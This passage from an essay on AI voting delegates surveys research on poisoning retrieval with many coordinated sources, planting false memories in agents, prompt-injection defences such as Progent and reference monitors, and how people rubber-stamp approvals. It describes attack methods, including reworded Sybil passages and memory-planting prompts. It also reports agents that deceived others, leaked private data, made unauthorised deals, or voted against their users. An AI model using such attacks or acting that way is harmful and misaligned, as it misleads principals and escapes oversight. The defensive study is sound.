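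The 2k rule assumes that an attacker controls few sources. An attacker can cheaply break that assumption by running many sources that seem independent (a Sybil attack). Six new websites are enough to outvote the eight honest sources in the example, and the Pravda network runs about 150 websites.

A campaign needs many pages only among the few that the delegate reads, not on the web as a whole. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) planted three differently worded passages per question and gave the model the five best matches. In 52.9% of cases, all three reached the top five and so formed a majority. When at least one got through, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG each gave the attacker's answer 51.2% of the time, hardly better than the 57.6% with no defence. Both also lowered accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%.

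These results are consistent with the proofs, which give no guarantee once hostile passages form a majority. But attacks with only two planted passages out of five still succeeded 51.9% of the time, presumably because many of the honest passages did not answer the question. The important figure is the hostile share of the sources that give an answer, and for an obscure bond measure, most of those sources could be hostile.

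Removing duplicate passages works only against attackers who don't bother to reword them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, wrote groups of six passages that support the same false answer in different words. A filter that looks for shared words caught every group of near-copies but none of the reworded groups. Filters that compare embeddings did better but also flagged honest pairs of passages on the same topic.

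| Similarity needed to flag a pair | Varied groups caught | Honest pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Ten sources make 45 pairs, so at the loosest setting a delegate would flag about five honest pairs for every question it researched.

Varied wording also makes the lie more convincing. Lee and Kim gave a model six planted passages, two passages that supported the correct answer, and two filler passages. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-copies and 22.8% when their wording varied. Near-copies still did harm. With them, the model answered only 16.4% of the questions correctly, and it mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer. Attackers who want a delegate to abstain may therefore not need to vary their wording.

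### Detecting coordination, and honest agreement

Planted passages have to be relevant enough for the search to return them and similar enough to each other to support one claim. CoordGuard, a filter by Li and colleagues, uses this by linking passages that are unusually similar to each other and closely match the question, then removing the most suspicious group. When it removed a group every time it found one, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.6% to 16.7%. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 32.8% to 19.2%, because the filter found a group to remove in about 90% of clean cases. A cautious setting kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks through. The suspicion score was higher for a poisoned set of passages than for a clean one only 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% for guessing.

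*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from a similar method. It fetches extra documents, removes near-copies, and then deletes the tightest relevant cluster of three or more documents. With five poisoned documents among ten candidates, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer at most 8% of the time on each of three question sets, compared with 37% to 46% with ReliabilityRAG.

Jiao and colleagues also tested what happens when honest sources agree. Accuracy stayed at 90% when they added near-copies of correct passages, but fell to 72% when they added paraphrases, and the filter deleted 35.6% of the good documents. They acknowledge that closely related honest documents can look like coordinated poison, and leave telling them apart as an open problem.

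Similar messages from many sources are common in ordinary politics. Unions give their members a template letter, parties circulate talking points, and local papers reprint the same agency story. If forty tenants post their own versions of a statement about Measure H, their posts cluster in the same way as posts from forty sock puppets. A filter that deletes such clusters would remove an organised group from the delegate's view because it was organised. It would also affect amateurs most, since a professional campaign can pay for varied wording and test its texts against the filter.

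It is better to count the group as one source than to delete it. Counting sources works for factual questions because independent errors tend to cancel out. If eleven sources are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time, but only 70% of the time if ten of them copied the eleventh. Forty versions of one statement are therefore roughly one piece of evidence about rents. Some principals also care how many tenants support the measure. The forty versions may be forty pieces of evidence about that, but only if forty real people wrote them, which similarity between the texts cannot establish.

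### What could stand in for counting

Some questions have a document that settles them. The text of Measure H determines what the measure would do in law, so the delegate should rely on it even if fifty websites misdescribe it. The delegate should read such texts first and count other sources only on questions the texts leave open, such as the measure's effect on rents. The treasurer's estimate deserves attention on that question, but it is a forecast from an office that may have an interest in the result.

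A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check, shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the document is true. The renter's mandate lets the tenants' union override her cost limit, so it matters whether the union supports the measure. One statement with the union's valid signature would settle that, no matter how many unsigned reports contradicted it.

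The delegate can also count owners instead of pages. If one company owns six of the eight favourable sources, the count by owner is 3 to 3, and the lead disappears. This catches networks whose common ownership is known, but a campaign can register its sites under different names. Checking a site's age helps slightly, since a site that has covered the city for ten years is harder to fake than one created last week. But attackers can buy old sites, and a genuine tenants' group may have formed only last month to respond to the measure. A comment is a separate source from the page it appears on, so the delegate should not attribute the newspaper's name or age to a stranger's remark under one of its articles.

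### Reliability weights and who sets them

A delegate could weight its sources instead of counting them equally. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this for a search over 120 health documents. They set the weights by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The software multiplied each document's score for matching the question by the weight of its source. Across ten questions, the relevant share of the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but the hostile share fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two questions.

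That result is weak, and the test was easy because every hostile document was labelled as either a user's post or AI-generated text. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon say that nobody has validated the weights and that an attacker who falsely labels a document as reliable escapes the penalty. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes an existing attack that builds signs of authority into the planted documents.

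Weights alone can also decide a vote. Suppose a delegate used this scale to count sources, and eight residents' posts put the cost of Measure H below $10 while three government documents put it above $10. At 0.40 each, the posts total 3.2 and beat the documents' 2.7. If the software classifies the posts as AI-generated, they total 2.4 and lose, even though the text of every source is unchanged.

With weighting, the leading answer is safe only if its lead exceeds twice the total weight of the sources that an attacker can switch to another answer. The posts lead by 0.5, so switching a single post would reverse the result, whereas the unweighted count of 8 to 3 survived two switches. Highly weighted sources also become more attractive targets, because altering one government page affects the result more than altering two residents' posts.

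A scale like this can favour a party without mentioning any. High weights for government documents help whoever is in office, and low weights for blogs hurt movements that established newspapers ignore. Weighting by search rank can also favour a party, though less visibly. For long lists of results, Shen and colleagues use weights that shrink by a tenth with each place, so the first of 50 documents weighs about 175 times as much as the last. The search company then effectively sets the weights, through a ranking it chose for other purposes.

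Learning the weights from experience doesn't automatically fix this. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried a version that raised or lowered the weights after each question. Government sources gained the most weight, while the weights for blogs and users' posts never changed, because the system updates only the types of source that reach the top five. A type that starts with a low weight may therefore never have it raised, even if its sources are reliable.

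If the operator sets the weight given to each source, one decision affects every principal it serves, and a government that set the weights would be judging its own critics. The principal has the best claim to set them, since choosing whom to believe is part of political judgment, but few people will fill in a table of weights, and those who do may exclude everyone they disagree with. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to publish default weights that the principal can change. The operator should publish them before it knows what is on the ballot and base them on how often each source has been right about claims that people could later check. The delegate should also repeat its count with equal weights and with a few other plausible sets of weights. If the result changes, the delegate should tell the principal that it depends on whom she trusts.

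### Why majorities cannot settle value questions

Counting sources can reduce error on a factual question, such as whether Measure H would add more than $10 a month to rents, because the answer is the same no matter who asks. Whether cheaper housing justifies higher city debt depends on what the delegate's principal values. The delegate can't learn those values from finding that eight of eleven pages say it does, because that count reflects who publishes pages.

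A majority rule returns a result even when a question has several valid viewpoints. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that on such questions their method would favour the view of the highest-ranked documents. They suggest that a future version could detect these cases and either summarise each viewpoint or ask the user. That is the right behaviour for a delegate, which should settle questions of value by its mandate and refer any the mandate does not cover to its principal.

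The delegate therefore has to separate factual questions from value judgments before it counts sources. On Measure H, it can count sources on the likely rent increase, then apply the renter's $10 limit regardless of what sources say the limit should be. Some questions mix the two. "Is the measure affordable?" sounds factual but contains a judgment about what the city should give up, and a campaign will prefer whichever wording suits it. The operator or the principal should set the wording, because a source that chooses the question can turn the count in its favor without adding any pages.

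For sources whose controllers are known, the requirement can be exact. The operator states a number k, and a tester may rewrite everything that any k controllers publish and add any number of pages in their names. If the leading answer to a factual question was ahead by more than 2k separately controlled sources, the tester must not be able to change it. No method described here guarantees protection against sites whose common owner stays hidden, so the operator should publish how many such sites it took to change an answer in tests.

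## Protecting the principal's mandate and the agent's memory

A hostile page can affect votes a delegate casts long after reading it, because the software saves text between votes. It saves the mandate, notes on past votes (such as "supports transit bonds when the cost to tenants is low"), and facts from the delegate's reading, such as who runs a website.

Suppose the renter's delegate is researching Measure B, the bus-lane bond, and reads a page that calls an invented Riverside Renters' Forum the official voice of the tenants' union. The claim doesn't affect the vote on Measure B, so nothing looks wrong, and the delegate saves it as a fact. Five months later, while researching Measure H, the delegate finds a statement by the Forum supporting the measure and recalls that the Forum speaks for the union. Because the union's support overrides the renter's $10 limit, the delegate votes yes. Neither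 text contained an instruction, and the first page may no longer be online.

Businesses already try to plant memories like this. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. A partisan news site could use the same button, and a delegate that saved the instruction would give that site extra weight on every later vote.

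### How false memories get in and come back

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested how often a single document could plant a false memory about an assistant's user. Each document was an ordinary text, such as a news article or legal filing, with an added passage designed to get the false memory saved. When six models managed their own memory, they saved false preferences or beliefs in 64% to 99.8% of cases, while the range was 14% to 86% when a separate program chose what to save.

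The researchers then started new conversations without the document. On related topics, the software retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. When it did, the memory affected the model's behaviour in 42% to 85% of conversations. On unrelated topics, the software retrieved it at most 8% of the time. A planted memory can therefore go unnoticed until its topic comes up. In politics, the attacker knows when that will happen because the ballot is public.

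Standing instructions not to save memories from documents gave uneven protection. One optimised version cut the success rate of attacks on Kimi-K2.6 from 95% to 6%, but an attack designed with knowledge of the defence raised it to 65%.

Agents that save more to memory are easier to poison. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, attacked two agents running on the same model. OpenClaw saved the attacker's content in 34% of cases and Hermes, which saves more freely, in 67%. The gap was widest for false facts presented as ordinary information, which OpenClaw saved in 8% of cases and Hermes in 65%. The best of the four injection detectors they tried caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal content.

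### What screening and ranking stopped

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how useful an agent's memory remains after someone plants false facts in it. The August study used Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's company, and LongMemEval, a standard set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short, ordinary exchanges that gave the same wrong answer. In one, a user asks how many Spotify playlists they have and the assistant answers 15, when the true number is 20. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the memory store. None contained an instruction, and nobody refined them by testing them against the system.

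The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis, which screens text before saving it, blocked none of the 360 false memories, though it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. A filter that checks only the text can't detect that 15 is wrong unless it already has the correct answer, 20.

Aegis has another defence, which acts when the software searches the memory. It scores each entry and passes the 15 highest-scoring ones to the model that answers. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

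score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely the entry matches the question. Trust depends on the channel the entry came through, and is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted content. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. At Aegis's default weights (w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15), that margin is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, so their similarity was higher by 0.32 and the defence had no measurable effect.

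Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.54. This kept out many false memories, but it could also keep out true ones. In a separate test with no false memories, Karunanidhi marked the entries with the right answers as untrusted.

| Contents of the memory | Trust weight (w_t) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine entries only | – | 85.0% |
| 1.2% false entries | Off | 30.0% |
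| 1.2% false entries | 0.15 | 31.7% |
| 1.2% false entries | 0.35 | 47.5% |
| No false entries, right answers marked untrusted | Off | 85.8% |
| No false entries, right answers marked untrusted | 0.35 | 4.2% |

In the last test, none of the entries with the right answers reached the model, and it declined to answer 96% of the time. The memory was useless, but the system would get a perfect score on the usual measure of security, how often the attacker's answer wins, because the memory contained no attacker's answer to repeat. That measure also misses attacks in which false entries push true ones out of the 15 places or leave the model unsure. Karunanidhi therefore reports utility retained, the share of the memory's normal accuracy that survives an attack. With no defence, utility retained was 35% (30 divided by 85).

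The last test is close to a delegate's normal situation, since nearly everything it saves about a measure comes from untrusted sources. If those facts share a store with the principal's statements, a high trust weight can push the facts out. If everything in the store is untrusted, the weight has no effect because it lowers every entry by the same amount. A delegate should therefore store the mandate separately from saved facts and load it in full for every vote, so that neither displaces the other.

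Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of search results that untrusted entries can fill, but hasn't tested this. For a delegate, it would make more sense to cap the share that sources controlled by any one party can fill. The study covers only one memory system, and a more determined attacker would probably do more damage. The study also assumes that the attacker knows the questions in advance, which is realistic for a ballot.

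### Two classroom experiments

Protecting a mandate achieves little if the mandate misrepresents the principal. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Andy Hall, Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew describe two experiments in a Stanford class of thirty undergraduates. Before the first, the students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test AI agents. In class, each student explained their views to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The software saved these views in a preferences.json file and copied the whole file into the agent's standing instructions. When the agents voted on the same ten proposals, they matched their students 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

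Two agents matched all ten votes. One student had noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten questions that would be hard for her. The other had told his agent to argue with his answers. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew put the odds of two perfect scores from coin flips at about 1 in 4,600. But the agents did better than coin flips on average, and if all thirty had been 62% accurate, at least two would get perfect scores about 3% of the time. That is still unlikely, but one class and ten proposals are too few to establish that either method works, and the experimenters say they need repeated tests. A larger model might also do better.

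Another student had Claude read the Substack newsletters she follows and write a political "constitution" for her from them. In a real delegate, this would be risky because it would let the newsletters' authors write part of her mandate. She would need to approve each line, and later issues of the newsletters must not update the constitution.

The following week, the agents met in a simulated legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens and could offer them to other agents in exchange for votes. The students could watch but couldn't edit, redirect or veto their agents' decisions. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the agreed vote, whatever the agent later decided.

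One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two proposals. The student said this fitted his preferences well. Another agent voted against its student every time and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its student cared most about. She suspected she had not given it enough in training to defend her position under pressure, and concluded it needed to know how strongly she held her beliefs. Many agents also paid for votes that were already going their way. The tokens had no value outside the game, and this was a single run with a small model, so the results give little idea of how often agents would behave like this.

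It does show what a bare list of positions leaves out. An agent with such a list can't tell which positions it may bargain away, so another agent might move it with an offer or mere persistence, without injecting any instruction. The classroom software enforced every deal but none of the students' limits. A mandate should therefore record how firmly the principal holds each view and what is not for trade. Ordinary code should check every deal against those limits before it becomes binding. The renter's mandate might include these entries:

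| View | Strength | For trade? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures may add at most $10 a month to rent, unless the tenants' union supports them | Firm | Never |
| Better bus service | Strong | Only for affordable housing |
| Opposition to new taxes | Mild | Yes |
| Abortion | She decides every vote herself | Never |

The experiment didn't test whether recording a view's strength makes a model defend it better. The check in code doesn't depend on that.

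### Who may change the mandate

Nothing derived from a source, including the delegate's own summaries, should be able to change the mandate. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways an attacker can make an untrusted claim look trustworthy: the agent paraphrases a web page into a note that looks like its own, a trusted tool repeats the claim, or several planted copies seem to confirm one another. Across eight models, these attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored each memory's content, the same rate as with no defence.

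The attacks never succeeded against Louck's own design, in which software records each entry's origin when saving it, and anything made from untrusted material stays untrusted. Untrusted material can trigger a payment or a settings change only if two independent trusted parties confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

Only the principal should be able to approve a change to the mandate, even if every other trusted party agrees to it. Each approval should cover one exact change, so that approval to raise a limit from $10 to $12 can't be used to raise it to $50.

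The principal needs a separate screen for approving mandate changes, and no link should be able to fill in a change. "Summarize with AI" buttons put a company's words where the user normally types, so software that trusts everything entered there would treat those words as the user's. The software should keep every version of the mandate with its date and approval, and the principal can sign each version cryptographically.

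Saved facts also need to stay out of the delegate's standing instructions, where the model may treat them as orders. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Cisco researchers found. A malicious software package wrote to the agent's memory. Because that memory fed into the agent's standing instructions, the attack influenced later sessions on other projects. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from those instructions.

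### Labels, expiry and recovery for saved facts

Every saved fact should carry a provenance label and an expiry date. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a similar proposal from the security firm Forcepoint to record where each memory came from and whether the user confirmed it. The label would show the renter's delegate that its claim about the Forum came from a stranger's page, so the delegate could check with the union before relying on it.

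Expiry dates matter because agents don't reliably forget. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one instruction in an agent's first task and tracked its effect through sequences of up to 60 tasks in five memory systems. The effect faded in four of them. In Letta, which keeps part of its memory permanently in the model's context, the instruction still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. The effect was much smaller when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, with no later tasks affected in Letta and at most about 5% in the other systems.

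The planted text also spread when agents retrieved it and saved new entries based on it. With attacks tuned to each memory system, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one of these newer entries. Deleting the original text would not have removed them. The software should therefore record which earlier entries each new one is based on, and a note based on a saved fact should expire when that fact does.

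Notes on past votes are easy to mistake for preferences. If someone manipulated the Measure B vote, the delegate's note about transit bonds would record the result of that manipulation as the renter's own view. Attackers can also invent such records. When Dash and colleagues planted false accounts of past tasks, OpenClaw saved 32% of them and Hermes saved 73%. A delegate should log how it voted and why, but treat the log as evidence of what the renter wants only after she confirms it.

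A delegate that votes a few times a year could delete its saved facts after each vote. Repeating the research would take little effort, and a hostile page could affect a later vote only if it was still online and the delegate found it again. The delegate would lose some useful knowledge, such as which forecasters have been right before.

If a false memory gets in, the operator needs a way to undo it. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that current agents typically add to or overwrite their memory, which makes a bad update hard to reverse, and proposes snapshots and version histories that let a user return to an earlier state. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also calls for a record that traces each entry to its origin through every later summary. With both, the operator could restore the delegate's memory to the day before it read about the Forum, reapply any mandate changes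 the renter has approved since, and tell her which votes relied on the false claim.

Until then, a false fact can still bias votes. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence, including the new design, which restricts an agent's actions but not its beliefs. A delegate should therefore recheck a saved fact before letting it decide a vote.

### Keeping the mandate up to date

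A mandate that only the principal can change will go out of date. The renter might buy a flat, or inflation might make her $10 limit too strict, and she may not think to tell her delegate. Low and Duys found it hard to get Habermolt users to return at all.

If the delegate asked the renter to update her mandate whenever it read something that conflicted with it, campaigns would control when it asked. In the week before the vote on Measure H, for example, a campaign could publish pages arguing that $10 limits are out of date. The renter would then get the question when the campaign was advertising most, and after enough of these questions she might start approving changes without reading them. Forcepoint's proposal to ask the user whenever a new memory contradicts an old one has the same weakness.

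The delegate should instead ask about the mandate on fixed dates and in response to the principal's own actions. It could review the mandate with the renter once a year, outside the campaign season, using questions the operator wrote in advance. It could also ask after she overrules two drafts on the same subject or mentions that she has moved. The questions should cover her circumstances and priorities without quoting a campaign. If a campaign has persuaded her, she can edit the mandate herself at any time.

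Even neutral questions can steer someone who has no settled view. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew found that Claude sometimes put into words a principle that felt right to them when they read it, but at other times they seemed to be letting Claude think for them. The delegate should therefore show the old entry beside any new wording, and keep using the old one if the renter doesn't answer. An outdated view may then decide a vote, so the delegate should tell her how old an entry is whenever it determines the position taken in a draft.

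A tester may feed the delegate any untrusted content over any number of sessions. Afterward, the mandate must still be identical to the version the principal last approved. If the tester then restores a snapshot taken before the first hostile page, the delegate must vote on a fixed set of test measures as it did at the time of the snapshot, apart from normal variation between runs.

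## Permissions: what a delegate may do without asking

A delegate with an intact mandate can still reach a bad decision because something it read was false or slanted. The harm depends on its permissions. If the delegate can only advise, the renter has a chance to notice the mistake before it affects a vote, but a delegate that can cast a final vote acts without that check.

### Eight powers, from reading to spending

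*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) sorts agents that handle cryptocurrency by how much they can do alone, from read-only analysis to signing transactions. The delegate's powers below are ordered similarly, roughly from least to most dangerous, based on the harm a hostile source could do through each and whether anyone could undo it.

| Power | What could go wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Default permission |
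|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Searches reveal the principal's views | No | Allowed, with searches that don't draw on the mandate |
| Summarise | A slanted summary misleads her | Yes, until she acts on it | Allowed, with sources shown |
| Recommend | She follows bad advice | Yes, until she votes | Allowed, with the deciding facts shown |
| Draft a comment | The text misstates her views or reveals too much | Yes, until publication | Drafting allowed, but publishing needs her approval |
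| Bargain | The delegate makes promises or reveals her limits | Only in part | Non-binding offers, within what the mandate lists as open to trade |
| Cast a revocable vote | A wrong vote stands because nobody cancels it | Yes, until voting closes | Allowed where the mandate settles the question, with immediate notice |
| Cast a final vote | A wrong vote counts | No | Needs her approval of that vote on that measure |
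| Spend money | The money goes to the attacker | Rarely | Off, unless she sets a cap and a list of payees |

The order is a matter of judgment. Spending comes last because it attracts thieves who have no interest in politics, though a final vote on a new constitution matters more than a $5 donation. Even reading needs a restriction, because a search can reveal the principal's views, and the delegate cannot take it back.

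Bargaining is risky even when the user gets the outcome they want. In *Trilemma* (2026), nine models acted as personal agents for users with conflicting interests. All nine did things nobody had asked for, including deceiving others, disclosing private information and making commitments their users had not authorised. The outcome usually matched what the user wanted, so a user would have had little reason to check how the agent achieved it. This is another reason to have code check every deal against the mandate before it becomes binding.

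### Three older rules

Computer security has had rules for limiting untrustworthy programs since the 1970s. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) shows that most recent defences outside the model are versions of a few of these rules.

Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions its task requires. A delegate researching Measure B needs to search and fetch pages, but not to send email. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, suggests in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that agents might receive each permission only when a task needs it and lose it immediately afterwards. The delegate might then get the voting tool only after it finishes its research.

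A reference monitor is a small fixed program outside the model that permits or blocks every action. It has to meet three conditions, and a delegate's designer could easily break any of them:

- **It is always invoked.** If the delegate can also log in to the ballot portal through an ordinary browser, it can vote without passing the monitor.
- **It is tamper-proof.** If the list of permissions is in a file that the delegate can edit, a hostile page can persuade the delegate to edit it.
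- **It is small enough to check.** If the monitor asks a language model whether an action seems reasonable, nobody can verify what it will permit, and an attacker can try to persuade that model too.

Biba's integrity model adds a rule about what a program has read. In the version that suits agents, reading a source lowers a program's trust level to that of the source, if the source's level is lower:

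trust(program) ← min(trust(program), trust(source))

The program may take an action only if

trust(program) ≥ trust(action)

Suppose the principal's instructions have level 1, web pages have level 0, and voting requires level 1. The Measure B delegate starts at level 1. When it opens the newspaper's analysis, its level falls to min(1, 0) = 0, and it may no longer vote. The privilege-dropping rule that David C relays has the same effect.

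### Least privilege applied to tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a system that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict the values the agent gives it. For Measure B, the rules might let the agent run any search, fetch any page, and save a draft for that measure only. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, so a hidden order to email the mandate would fail even if the model obeyed it.

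Writing such rules by hand for every task would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. The change requires approval if they would, and otherwise takes effect automatically. Even if a hostile page tricks the model into requesting permission to send email, the agent cannot get that permission without approval.

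On AgentDojo, a standard test set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another test set, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The setting for these results was deliberately unfavourable, as the system approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every such request on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The reviewer had few decisions to make because only 6% of the proposed changes would have widened permissions. A small independent re-test by Narisetty and colleagues also found a large reduction in attack success.

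These figures measure protection against control hijack. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into favouring one valid product over another. If a delegate is allowed to vote on Measure B, "yes" and "no" are both permitted calls, so Progent has no basis for blocking either. It also does not cover attacks on text output, which is all a delegate produces when it summarises or recommends.

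### Letting a vote depend on evidence

Biba's rule, applied strictly, would forbid the delegate from voting on anything it had researched. It could vote only on the basis of its mandate, without knowing what the measure would cost. The designer therefore needs a trust upgrade, as with provenance labels. The upgrade should apply to one vote and leave the delegate at the low trust level, so that it still could not send the mandate to anyone or change its own permissions.

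No program can check whether a vote rests on good evidence the way Progent checks a tool call. The available safeguards either have a person make the decision or limit the damage from a wrong one.

| Trust upgrade | What it adds | How it fails | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | The principal authorises the exact vote | She approves without reading, or reads a slanted summary | Final votes |
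| Delay with a right to cancel | Time for someone to notice a mistake | Nobody looks | Revocable votes |
| Cap on stakes | A limit on the harm from any one decision | Many small decisions add up | Routine votes and spending |
| Return to advice | The delegate does not vote | The principal doesn't vote either | Questions the mandate does not settle |

The value of a delay depends on where in the process it comes. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project governed by token-holder vote, lost about $180 million in April 2022. An attacker borrowed roughly $1 billion in cryptocurrency through a flash loan, which must be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy more than two-thirds of the voting power and approve a proposal that transferred the project's funds. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately, so the vote, transfer and repayment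 all took place in one transaction.

The proposal had been public for about a day, but members had little reason to expect it to pass until the attacker borrowed the votes. A delay between the vote and the transfer would have given them time to react, if somebody had the power to cancel the transfer. As Algithami notes, nobody can undo a completed blockchain transaction. No AI was involved, but a campaign that manipulated many delegates at once could also produce a sudden majority. Bodies that accept votes from delegates should therefore wait before carrying out the result.

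For a single delegate, the delay has to end before voting closes. The delegate could cast a revocable vote a week early, tell the renter at once, and let her change it until the deadline. It should not switch the vote itself during that week, because false documents worked best on research agents when they arrived just before the agents wrote their reports. It can send her any important news instead. This arrangement protects only people who read their messages. Silence may be an acceptable answer for a minor revocable vote, but it should not count as approval of a final one.

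Capping the stakes for each person does little to limit an attack on many people at once. A cap might let a DAO member's delegate vote with 100 of her 10,000 tokens, or let a citizen's delegate vote alone only on measures below a certain cost. This keeps each mistake small, but a text that sways one delegate would probably sway others running on the same model. The operator should also limit how many votes its delegates can cast on one measure without confirmation. With a limit of 50,000, a text that shifted 2% of those votes would move about 1,000, compared with 20,000 if a million delegates voted without a limit.

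In an isolated case, the safest choice is for the delegate to go back to advising its principal, and it should do so whenever the mandate leaves the question open. This is less safe as an automatic response to suspected tampering. If finding a hidden instruction always stopped a delegate from voting, a campaign could plant obvious instructions on pages that its opponents' delegates read. Those delegates would all leave the vote to their principals, and some of the principals would never vote.

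### Do people read what they approve?

People often approve requests out of habit, which weakens human confirmation, the obvious safeguard for a final vote. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

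Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Still, other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

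Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent shows them before starting work, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Approving a delegate's vote a few times a year is more like reviewing a plan, so people are likely to do it more carefully, though nobody seems to have measured this. A delegate that also asked about every search would probably leave its principal less attentive when approving votes.

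People also approve actions they never requested, even when the actions are described in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They did distinguish between actions, since 88% let the assistant call the airport about a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

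Another group in the same study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action. Participants approved two-thirds of the requests that "ask" rules produced. That rate may be high partly because people who chose "never" did not get any requests.

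A delegate that lets its principal choose "ask" for everything would give her little protection. The operator should set firm defaults, such as never sending the mandate to anyone, and have the delegate ask only about decisions that belong to the principal.

### What the approval screen should show

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted. Similarly, a delegate could ask to post a comment about Measure H that it had based, several steps earlier, on the renter's private limits.

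The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each. Half of the decisions were about actions that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
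| The call, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, first the exact call and then the user's instructions and the earlier steps. Also stating the combined effect seemed to help, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about one forbidden action in four. The recording software behind that screen did better when it blocked actions itself, cutting the share of runs in which one agent caused a forbidden effect from 43.3% to 5.0%. Code should enforce every limit it can check, and the principal should decide the rest.

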